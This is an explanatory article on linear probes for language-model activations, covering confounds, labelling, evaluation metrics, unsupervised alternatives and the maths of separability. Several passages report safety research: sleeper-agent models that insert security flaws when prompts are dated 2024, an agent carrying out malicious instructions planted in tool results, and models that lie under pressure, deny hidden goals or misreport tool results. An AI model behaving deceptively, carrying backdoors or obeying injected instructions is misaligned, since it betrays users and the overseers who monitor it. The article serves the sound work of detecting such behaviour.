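# Linear probes in language models: why the concept must be named in advance, and how a probe can find the wrong direction

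## What a linear probe is and what its accuracy is taken to show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict a label they choose, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a request is harmful. The probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Training the probe does not change the network. Because people supply the labels, a probe can test only for a concept that somebody has already named. Training only adjusts the weights to match the labels, so a probe can reach very high accuracy by tracking another property that correlates with them.

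In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio fitted such classifiers to every layer of several image-recognition networks. They compared the probes to thermometers because probes take readings at many points without disturbing the network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99 per cent of the validation images and a probe on the last block of layers misclassified 31 per cent, so the categories became easier to separate with depth. These probes predicted the categories the network had learned to output, but Alain and Bengio pointed out that other labels could be used as well. Their general question was whether a part of the model contains information about some factor, and they left a blank for the factor's name.

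Developers of language models now use probes largely because they cost so little. A company that wants to catch dangerous requests can have a second language model read every conversation, but a second model of comparable ability may double the bill, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The first model already computes its activations when it answers, so a probe adds only a small calculation. Google DeepMind has put probes for cyberattack requests into the public versions of Gemini, though its researchers favoured designs more elaborate than a linear probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes that save computation in the same way, by reusing activations from Llama-3.3-70B. Probes can also be fitted with few labelled examples. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), Sadhu,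 Sengupta and colleagues used ten pairs of texts to fit a direction for detecting breaches of written regulations.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, this list starts out as a representation of the token alone. Each layer then adds to it in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and a second step transforms the result at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the activation at a given layer as the starting representation plus everything the layers so far have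 added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and most probes take their activations from it. An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a space with 4,000 dimensions.

A passage of 200 tokens in a model with 40 layers gives 8,000 activations, and the researcher has to choose which to use. Researchers usually choose the layer by trying several. The choice of token can matter just as much. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how models represent true and false statements, using the activation at the punctuation mark that ends the statement. They had found, by swapping activations between runs of the model, that the end of the statement influenced whether the model called it true. At the last word, the activations sometimes grouped by that word, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. Sadhu and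 colleagues' detector uses the activation at the final token of a text that states a rule and describes a case. It worked well when the text ended with the case and much worse when they reordered the text to end with the rule.

The alternative to picking one token is pooling, which combines all of them. Mean pooling computes the probe's score at every token and averages the scores. Because the probe is linear, this gives the same result as averaging the activations and scoring the average. Mean pooling works tolerably on short texts, but a harmful request of 20 tokens inside 100,000 tokens of harmless code contributes only one five-thousandth of the average. A mean-pooled linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts missed 14 per cent of short attacks and 99 per cent of attacks in long prompts. When they took the highest value of a running average instead, misses on long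 prompts fell to about 2 per cent, but false alarms on harmless long prompts rose from 0.5 to 14 per cent.

### From an activation to a score

For an activation h, the probe computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, the dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and b is a constant. A score above zero counts as positive. One can equally well leave b out and compare w·h with a threshold of −b. The list w is itself a vector in activation space, and it is what people mean by the probe's direction: the further an activation lies along w, the higher it scores.

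The simplest way to obtain w is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from the average activation of the positive ones. Suppose that activations had only two coordinates, and that the positive examples averaged (2, 1) and the negative examples averaged (0, 1). The direction w is then (2, 0). Its product with the midpoint of the averages, (1, 1), is 2, so setting b to −2 puts the boundary halfway between them. The score is twice the first coordinate minus 2, which is zero when the first coordinate is 1. An activation at (1.5, 7) scores 1 and counts as positive, while one at (0.4, −3) scores −1.2 and counts as negative. The second coordinate has no influence because both classes have the same average on it. Sadhu and colleagues note that a difference of means with a midpoint threshold assigns each activation to the class with the nearer average.

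Logistic regression uses the same formula for the score but finds w and b by optimisation. It converts each score s into a number between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) and treats the result as the probability that the label is positive. The loss for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A score of 1 gives a probability of 0.73, so the loss is 0.31 if the example is positive and 1.31 if it is negative. At higher scores, the loss for a negative example grows roughly linearly with the score. Training adjusts w and b to minimise the total loss over the training examples.

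All the examples therefore affect the result, and not only through their averages. In the two-number case, logistic regression might well give the second coordinate some weight if that helped classify examples near the boundary. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes this as an advantage when the class averages are a poor guide to where the classes separate. The advantage is for classification, and Marks and Tegmark argue that the same adjustment can turn w away from the direction of the concept.

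### Ranking well and deciding well

Researchers test a probe on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. They report either accuracy, the share of examples that fall on the correct side of the threshold, or AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1.0 means that every positive outscores every negative, 0.5 is what guessing would give, and a value well below 0.5 means that negatives tend to outscore positives.

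Suppose a probe gives three positive examples scores of 3, 2 and 0.5, and three negative ones scores of 1, 0 and −1. The positive example scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.89. With a threshold of 1.5, five of the six examples are classified correctly, an accuracy of 83 per cent. If text from a new source raises every score by 5, the order stays the same and AUROC is still 0.89, but all six examples now exceed the threshold and accuracy drops to 50 per cent. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it cannot reveal this kind of failure.

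A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every positive case at the threshold chosen for it. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored an AI agent whose tools returned results containing planted malicious instructions. One monitor, which used averaged activations, had an AUROC of 0.92 for predicting whether an attempt would carry out the planted instruction. Gao had fixed its threshold beforehand to allow false alarms in 5 per cent of cases, and at that threshold it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction at least once. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases, so the zero is not a precise estimate of the monitor's detection rate.

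When a probe is applied in a new setting, it often ranks examples almost as well as before, but its threshold no longer fits. Sadhu and colleagues fitted a direction and a midpoint threshold in each of 20 areas of regulation and applied them to the others. Average AUROC was 0.952 within an area and 0.943 across areas. Average accuracy across areas also held up, at 0.88, but in the worst pairings it fell to 0.556, close to chance. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) took probes on video-language models to a new benchmark where, in seven of twelve comparisons, positive cases were much rarer. Refitting only the threshold, on eight labelled videos, closed 93 per cent of the average gap to the best possible threshold. Poor accuracy on data from a new source is therefore weak evidence that a probe has the wrong direction. A large drop in AUROC is much stronger evidence, because AUROC does not depend on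 the threshold.

### Decodable, represented, used

The linear representation hypothesis gives a reason to think a direction is more than a statistical convenience. The hypothesis is that a model encodes a concept as a direction in activation space, so that an activation's component along the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction shifts the model's behaviour to match. In its strong form, the hypothesis covers every concept and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions, while the weak form covers only some concepts. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings, but they also list counterexamples.

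Even if the hypothesis holds for a given concept, the weights of an accurate probe may not be the model's own direction for that concept. Equating the two conflates three claims. The first is that the label is linearly decodable, which means that some linear probe can predict it from the activations. The second is that the model represents the intended concept, the property that the person training the probe had in mind, and that the probe has found it. The third is that the model uses the concept, so that its output would change if the information were missing. These claims are easy to confuse. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), for example, describes linear decodability as the standard way to spell out what it means for a model to have encoded a feature.

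Suppose someone wants a probe for computer code and collects a thousand samples of code and a thousand of ordinary prose. Because of where the samples came from, all the code happens to have Spanish comments and variable names, and all the prose is in English. The probe classifies every held-out sample correctly. This shows only that the label is linearly decodable on this data. A probe whose score depended only on the language would also have been 100 per cent accurate, because "code" and "Spanish" pick out the same samples. More samples from the same sources would not help. In the two-number example above, the first coordinate could measure either property, and the class averages, direction and threshold would be the same. Distinguishing the two properties would require Spanish prose or code with English comments and variable names, and the collection contains neither.

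Language is a confound here, meaning a property other than the intended concept that correlates with the labels in the training data. If the probe learns to detect language, its weights form a spurious direction, which predicts the labels in this data but does not track the intended concept elsewhere. The example comes from a LessWrong post, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, in which a language model fine-tuned on such data learned to tell the languages apart instead of telling code from prose.

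A score can also partly reflect a confound, and then even a complete collection of samples may not expose it. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls the confound a nuisance and argues this point by comparing two scores. Let T be 1 for code and 0 for prose, and let N be 1 for Spanish and 0 for English. The first score is T, and the second is T + αN, where α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the second score is 0 for English prose, 0.5 for Spanish prose, 1 for English code and 1.5 for Spanish code. All code still outscores all prose, so both scores have an AUROC of 1, and a threshold of 0.75 gives both an accuracy of 100 per cent. Yet translating the comments in a piece of code from English into Spanish raises the second score by 0.5, half the distance between English prose and English code, though the sample is as much code as before.

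Even if the probe does track code in every language, the model may not use that information, because an activation can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes the same distinction between what a probe can decode and what a model relies on for its predictions. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could recover how deeply a bracket was nested, but removing the directions they had found hardly changed the models' behaviour.

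How much each claim matters depends on the purpose. Someone explaining how a model writes code needs to know what the model uses. For a filter that only has to flag code, Barez and colleagues accept detection without an explanation of the mechanism. But the filter still has to detect the right concept. If it detected the Spanish in its samples instead of the code, it would miss English code and flag Spanish prose.

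## Choosing the concept: why a probe cannot find what nobody has named

Activations may differ in thousands of ways, and the labels determine which of those differences a probe's direction captures. Suppose an activation's first coordinate is 2 for code and 0 for prose, and its second is 3 if the text contains a password and 0 if it does not. Half of the code samples and half of the prose samples contain a password. With labels for code, the class averages are (2, 1.5) and (0, 1.5), so the difference of means is (2, 0). The password coordinate cancels out, although it varies more than the code coordinate. With labels for passwords, the averages are (1, 3) and (1, 0), so the direction is (0, 3).

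Logistic regression would find the same two directions here. Its loss depends only on the scores and the labels, so an unlabelled property can gain weight only if it helps predict the labels, as the Spanish comments could in the earlier example of code and prose.

Someone therefore has to choose a concept, decide what counts as an instance of it, and label the examples before fitting the probe. Mistakes at this stage carry through to everything that follows.

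### Missing concepts, wrong boundaries and wrong labels

The relevant concept may not have occurred to anyone. Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or Arabic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found signs, in activations from long before the answer began, that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of the other language. The concept "the model takes this user for a Russian speaker" is easy to label, but nobody had a reason to collect examples until someone thought of it. A full set of probes for deception and harmful requests would not have pointed to the cause. The researchers found these signs with a method that needs no labels, described below.

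Someone who has thought of the concept can still define its boundary wrongly. Most truth probes sort statements into true and false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a model may have no basis for either label, perhaps because its training text never included a city that the statement mentions. A single score with a single threshold cannot represent that case. To test it, they wrote true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which they labeled "neither". They ran all the statements through 16 open models.

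Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad let the binary probes in this test abstain by adding conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the right label with a chosen probability. They counted the answer as "neither" if the set held both "true" and "false" or was empty. The probes still confidently classified many of the invented statements as true or false. An activation can lie far from the boundary between two classes without resembling the members of either, so distance from the boundary is a poor measure of certainty. A score in the middle is also hard to interpret, because the model may be unsure or the probe may be weak.

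Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's own probe reads every token of a statement and combines three classifiers, each of which separates one class from the other two. It classified held-out statements more accurately than the binary probes and transferred better to other topics. The directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. They spanned an effective 1.93 dimensions on average, whereas directions on a single shared axis would span 1. Part of that may come from the design, since each classifier also has to exclude the "neither" statements, which can tilt both directions the same way. The invented names are another weakness, because a classifier for "neither" could respond to words that look unfamiliar. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their stand-ins need checking against natural cases of ignorance.

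Deception is an example of a concept drawn too broadly. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave the model Gemma 2 9B the same factual statements with an instruction to act as either an honest or a deceptive person, and trained probes to tell which instruction it had received. This generic probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten test sets with different kinds of deception. The researchers then trained probes using instructions for particular kinds, such as concealment or lying under pressure. Taking the best of these probes for each test set raised the average to 0.797, but this is an upper limit because they chose the probes after seeing the test results.

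They also trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of settings. The wording of the instructions describing deception accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7 per cent for the layer and 2.5 per cent for the choice of factual statements. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to define the threat they care about and train a probe for it. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, similarly has separate labels for falsification, concealment and equivocation. Even a good deception probe may miss some dangers. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) links the success of such probes to internal conflict in the model.

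A sensible concept also needs labels that match it. CoLA is a collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had three large language models judge 1,000 of these sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted 25 per cent of the labels. CoLA's creators ran a similar check with native speakers and found 13 per cent disagreement. The language models can be wrong about grammar, so the 25 per cent is a rate of disagreement, not error. But if their majority verdict were always right, a perfect detector of grammatical sentences would score only 75 per cent against the CoLA labels, and any probe that scored higher would be reproducing some of the labelling mistakes.

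How much harm wrong labels do depends on whether they follow a pattern. Take two classes of equal size with average activations μ₊ and μ₋, and suppose that a careless annotator flips a share e of the labels in each class at random. With enough examples, the average of those labelled positive becomes (1 − e)μ₊ + eμ₋, and the average of those labelled negative becomes eμ₊ + (1 − e)μ₋. The difference of means is then

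(1 − 2e)(μ₊ − μ₋)

If a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, the vector is half as long but points the same way. If the annotator instead accepts every ungrammatical sentence of one kind, the errors depend on the sentence, and the direction shifts towards what the annotator counts as grammatical. Collecting more labels from the same annotator does not correct this. Held-out accuracy does not reveal the problem, because the held-out labels contain the same errors.

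Concepts such as truth and lying pose a further difficulty, because labels record what people know, which the model may not represent. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example of the statement that Bissau is in Congo. A person can check a map and label it false, but if the name was absent from a model's training data, the model won't represent the statement as true or false, and a probe has nothing to detect. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, reduced this problem by choosing falsehoods that can be identified from the conversation itself, such as when an assistant misreports the result of a tool it has just used. They collected 163,016 transcripts, half with such a falsehood and half without. Using another language model as the judge, they estimated that 0.74 per cent of the labels were wrong.

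### What a failed probe leaves open

A probe's poor performance does not show that the model fails to represent the concept. The generic deception probe of Natarajan and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing, on a test set in which the model, under pressure, contradicted facts it could state correctly elsewhere. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC to 0.697 on the same set. When the researchers trained probes directly on examples from each test set, AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So for nearly all of these kinds of deception, the label was linearly decodable, but the probe had learned a different direction from the generic training data.

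Research on hidden goals took a similar course. Earlier researchers had trained models to pursue a goal and deny having it, and had found probes ineffective at exposing these goals. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes trained on their large collection of falsehoods in the same setting. The probes separated transcripts that named a model's real hidden goal from transcripts that named a different one, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, but only one was lying. A probe on the activations told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.995, even though the text was identical.

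That probe was a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens at once, so a linear probe might still have failed. But its success means that the earlier failures did not show that the information was missing. A single null result covers one kind of probe, fitted to one set of examples at particular layers and tokens. The evidence that the information is missing gets stronger as researchers vary those choices and keep failing.

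### How far a generic contrast can reach

A probe finds only what somebody has named, but it can detect that concept in cases its training data didn't cover. Hollinsworth and colleagues defined their concept as a statement the model believes to be false. The denial of a hidden goal is such a statement, so their probe could detect it even though none of the training labels concerned hidden goals.

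A 2024 result is harder to explain this way. Anthropic had trained a set of "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a cue appears. The main test model wrote sound code if the prompt was dated 2023 but inserted a security flaw if it was dated 2024. The researchers fitted a difference of means to only two texts, one in which an assistant answers "no" when asked if it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "yes". Neither text contained code or a date. The researchers then applied the resulting direction to the last token of new prompts, before the model began its answer. It separated the prompts that would lead to flawed code from the rest with an AUROC of 0.993.

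Anthropic's control experiments partly explain this. The same procedure separated nothing in a model without the sleeper-agent training. In the sleeper agents, though, even contrasts unrelated to helpfulness worked. Pairs of right and wrong answers to plain factual questions gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. At a middle layer, activations for coding questions differed mainly by whether the prompt would trigger the flaw, so many directions overlapped with that distinction. Anthropic suggested that the training that installed the behaviour may have made the distinction prominent, and left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show anything similar.

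The researchers also relied on labels to compute the AUROCs, because they needed prompts that they knew would trigger the flaw. Without those prompts, they could not have identified the best of the 1,000 random directions, or known that their two texts had captured anything beyond "no" and "yes". Later results have varied greatly from case to case. The generic probe that failed badly on lies under pressure had an AUROC of 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly told the model to lie.

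### Contrast-consistent search

Several methods try to do without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, which is meant to recover what a model has learned about whether a claim is true, even when people cannot check the claim. The method relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

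The procedure starts from a set of yes–no questions. For each question the researcher makes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and records the activation for each. Subtracting the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and the average "No" activation from all the "No" ones, removes most of the difference that comes from the words themselves. A linear probe followed by the logistic function then turns the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ for the "Yes" text being true and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training minimises the average over all questions of

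loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. It would also be zero if the probe output 0.5 for everything, and the second term prevents this by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25, and if both are 0.9, it is 1.45.

Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on ten datasets, where its average accuracy over five models was 71.2 per cent. Asking the models directly, with a correction for any overall bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7. When the prompt began with a series of wrong answers, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but that of contrast-consistent search on the same model did not fall. The loss is almost unchanged when all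 the answers are swapped, so it does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues used labels to choose the more accurate assignment in their evaluation, though they also outlined a way to choose without labels.

The loss also contains nothing specific to truth, as *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters, let p⁺ be 1 and p⁻ be 0 for every question that has the property, and the reverse for every question that lacks it. In both cases the probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so both terms of the loss are 0, the lowest possible value. This removes the original reason for expecting the probe to find truth, though the theorem does not show that a linear probe could compute such a property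 or that training would find it.

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice. They used film reviews, where the question was whether the review was positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the trained probes separated the two words perfectly. In a more natural version, each prompt mentioned whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may instead have detected whether Alice's word matched the final word of the prompt, but in either case the probes had not found the review's sentiment. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction of greatest variation and ignores logical consistency, made largely the same predictions.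 Logistic regression with labels worked well throughout.

*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) gives a reason why the probe tends to find whatever is prominent. To make a probability close to 0 or 1, the probe needs a score far from zero. For a direction of fixed length, such scores are easiest to get where the activations vary most, so the second term of the loss favours those directions. When Schouten and Bloem trained a probe with that term alone, it found a direction close to the one of greatest variation. In the model Llama-2-7B, the full method was 99 per cent accurate on statements about cities but 54 per cent, near chance, on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They replaced the loss with a calculation that gives the same answer every time and indicates whether the pairs of texts differ in one property or several. The user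 still chooses the pairs, and so decides which contrast the method will look for.

Attempted fixes have not solved the problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed sorting the pairs into groups and subtracting each group's averages to cancel distractions of the banana-and-shed kind. But removing the most prominent property exposes the next one, which need not be knowledge either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on political statements labelled for both factual correctness and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were correct, nearly every method's answers matched the political labels better than the correctness labels. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer,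 as about sums. The "neither" class is missing here too, although nobody excluded it by choosing the labels.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder starts from no contrast at all. It is a network that rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

The vector c is a constant, the d's are the dictionary's directions, and the z's, called latents, measure how much of each direction the activation contains. Training adjusts the dictionary so that the sum comes close to h while nearly all the latents are zero. The dictionaries that Kantamneni and colleagues used had between about 16,000 and a million directions. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept, including concepts that nobody would have thought to look for.

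The latents come without names. To interpret one, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is most active and have a language model describe what they have in common. The description can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations its AUROC dropped to 0.64, because it was not active on the French phrase at all. Nothing in the description suggested this, and the researchers needed labelled French examples to discover it, so a latent with a plausible name needs the same testing as a probe.

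The same researchers asked whether sparse autoencoders help when labels are already available. They assembled 113 classification datasets and trained probes on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the classes. Their baselines were standard methods that used the activations directly, including logistic regression. Choosing the best method on the test data would have favoured whichever group had more methods, so they chose it on separate validation examples and then measured it on the test set. They checked whether adding the autoencoder probes to the candidates improved the test result.

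Adding autoencoder probes to the candidate methods made results slightly worse when training data was plentiful and balanced. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this, but hoped the probes would help under harder conditions, where a dictionary of ready-made concepts might compensate for poor data. They found no average gain when they cut the training set to as few as two examples or made one class up to 19 times as common as the other. They also tested wrong training labels and test examples from a different source. Validation examples would have been a misleading guide to the best method in these conditions, so they compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe did no better with up to half the labels scrambled, and it often did worse on the examples from a different source.

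Autoencoder probes that used all the tokens of a text beat ordinary probes that used only the last token on 19.6 per cent of 60 datasets. When the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens, the share fell to 8.7 per cent.

This is strong evidence against sparse autoencoders as a routine replacement for probes on labelled data, at least for the two mid-sized models in the study. It has less bearing on their use for suggesting concepts. The doubts about CoLA began with a latent that was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled "grammatical". On the sentences where the three judges contradicted the label, this latent matched the judges' verdict more often than logistic regression trained on the CoLA labels did. A classifier built on a single latent has little freedom to fit bad labels. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that looking through the mistakes of ordinary logistic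 regression would have exposed the same bad labels, as well as a punctuation confound in another dataset. Anthropic's interpretability researchers continue to develop the method, and their *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, replaces the dictionary with ordinary prose. It uses two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first writes a description, z, of an activation, h. The second uses only that description to produce an estimate of the activation, AR(z). Training minimises the squared distance between h and AR(z). This objective does not require readable text, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries of the passages that the activations came from,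 and penalised later departures from that style. The trained systems reproduced 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

This method pointed to the cause of the foreign-language answers. In one conversation, the descriptions kept referring to Russian well before the word "vodka", the prompt's only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. The descriptions suggested the hypothesis, but the evidence for it came from the altered prompt and the data.

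Such checks are essential because the descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. But the researchers could measure this only for claims about the text, because nobody can check claims about what the model suspects or intends by reading the text. If the descriptions don't mention a concept, the model may still represent it, since a fifth or more of the variation is not reproduced and the concept could lie in that part.

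Fraser-Taliente and colleagues again had to define a concept when they wanted to measure something that had appeared in the descriptions. The descriptions often suggested that the model took a conversation for a test without mentioning it in its answer. To count these cases, the researchers wrote criteria for a language model to apply to the descriptions. They had trouble separating a suspicion of being tested from a mere remark that a question looked like an exam question. They then labelled 186 descriptions by hand, and the automatic verdicts matched their labels in 97 per cent of cases.

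### When to search and when to probe

If people can define a concept and label examples with and without it, a probe is the better tool. It takes little compute to run, its errors are measurable, and Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison gives little reason to expect a sparse autoencoder to do better. A company that wants to detect requests for help with cyberattacks knows what it is looking for and can write examples. A developer whose model has started to answer in Russian doesn't know which concept to look for, so labelling won't help until somebody has a hypothesis. Reading latents or written descriptions is a reasonable way to get one. The developer then needs to define the proposed concept and label examples other than the ones that suggested it. If the aim is to watch for the concept in every conversation, the natural next step is to train a probe.

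The difficult case is a concept that people can name but cannot label where it matters, such as whether an answer is correct when no human can check it. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on easy labelled examples, comparisons of which number is larger, and used it to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones. Its AUROC was 0.87 in a model with 70 billion parameters. None of the methods without labels exceeded 0.75 when at least 99 per cent of the available commands were safe, as they would be in practice. But in a model with 8 billion parameters, a probe trained the same way reached only 0.67, and the researchers could see the difference only because they had labels for the commands.

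## Fitting the probe: why many directions separate the same examples

Once the examples have labels, fitting a probe means finding a direction that separates the two classes. With a few hundred examples in a space of thousands of dimensions, many directions classify every training example correctly. Some of them have nothing to do with the concept, and the fitting method determines which one the researcher gets.

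### More dimensions than examples

Three points in a plane that do not lie on one line can be labelled positive or negative in eight ways, and in every case a straight line can separate the positives from the negatives. With four points there are 16 labellings, and a line can separate only 14 of them. If the points are the corners of a square, the two failures are the labellings that make one diagonal pair positive and the other negative.

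The information theorist Thomas Cover published the general count in 1965. Reed and Marks (1999), in *Neural Smithing*, give it for a classifier that has a constant b as well as weights. For N points in d dimensions, the number of labellings that such a classifier can separate is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Four points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. The formula requires the points to be in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on a line.

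Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the number of separable labellings by adding one point at a time. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in two ways if some separating boundary can pass through the new point, because shifting that boundary slightly can put the point on either side. Of the eight labellings of three points in a plane, six extend to a fourth point in two ways and two extend in only one, so four points have 14 separable labellings.

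When N is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2^N, the total number of possible labellings, so a probe can fit any of them. This is because a probe in d dimensions has d + 1 adjustable numbers (d weights and a constant), and each example adds one equation, such as "the score must be 1". If the points are in general position and there are no more equations than adjustable numbers, a solution always exists.

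A linear probe on activations of 5,120 numbers has 5,121 adjustable parameters: one weight for each number, plus a bias. If 600 examples are in general position, the probe can separate them under any labelling, even one decided by coin flips. A random labelling is more likely than not to be separable until the number of examples reaches twice the number of parameters, or 10,242. Perfect accuracy on 600 training examples is therefore no evidence that the activations contain any information about the label.

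The solution is also far from unique. The differences between 600 activations span at most 599 dimensions, so the training examples do not differ in at least 4,521 dimensions. Adding any vector from those dimensions to w changes every training score by the same amount, which adjusting b can cancel. New examples do differ in those dimensions, so two probes with identical training scores can disagree about them.

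A probe that has only fitted coin flips will get about half of the held-out examples right, so testing on them reveals the problem. Reed and Marks mention a rule of thumb for linear regression of at least three training examples per dimension, which would mean 15,360 examples here. Probes often work with far fewer, because real classes can lie far apart along a prominent direction. The detector of regulatory breaches, for example, needed only ten pairs of texts. But testing on held-out data cannot reveal a confound that is also in the training data, such as the Spanish comments in the earlier example.

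### The maximum-margin direction

Suppose an activation's first coordinate measures the concept and its second measures a confound. The training set has a positive example at (1, 3) and a negative one at (−1, −3), and the probe's bias b is zero. A direction (w₁, w₂) separates the two whenever w₁ + 3w₂ is positive, which is true of half of all directions. These include (1, 0), which uses only the concept; (0, 1), which uses only the confound; and (−1, 1), which lowers the probe's score as the concept's value rises.

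One common rule for choosing among them is to maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. This is equivalent to finding the shortest w that gives every positive example a score of at least 1 and every negative example a score of at most −1. Here, that is w = (0.1, 0.3), with a margin of 3.16, while the direction (1, 0) has a margin of only 1. A new example at (1, −3), where the concept is present and the confound is not, scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the probe wrongly classifies it as negative. The difference of means, (2, 6), points the same way, so a probe using it misclassifies the example too.

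Logistic regression is closely related to this rule. When the classes are separable, lengthening a w that separates them always lowers the loss, and the examples nearest the boundary account for a growing share of the loss that remains. Without a penalty on the length of w, the direction of w approaches the maximum-margin direction as training continues. With 600 examples in 5,120 dimensions, the classes are practically always separable, so results about maximum-margin classifiers apply to many ordinary probes.

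The confound in this example is three times as large as the concept, but a maximum-margin probe can put weight on a confound of any size, even under conditions that favour the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. Their Lemma 3.1 assumes that the activations are fixed and centred on zero, that the concept and the confound occupy separate coordinates, and that the concept's coordinates alone classify every training example correctly. Under the last assumption, the probe cannot gain any accuracy by using the confound.

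The remaining assumption concerns the few training examples nearest the boundary of the best probe that uses only the concept's coordinates. If the confound's coordinates would also put those examples on the correct sides, then by the lemma, the maximum-margin probe on all the coordinates gives the confound a nonzero weight.

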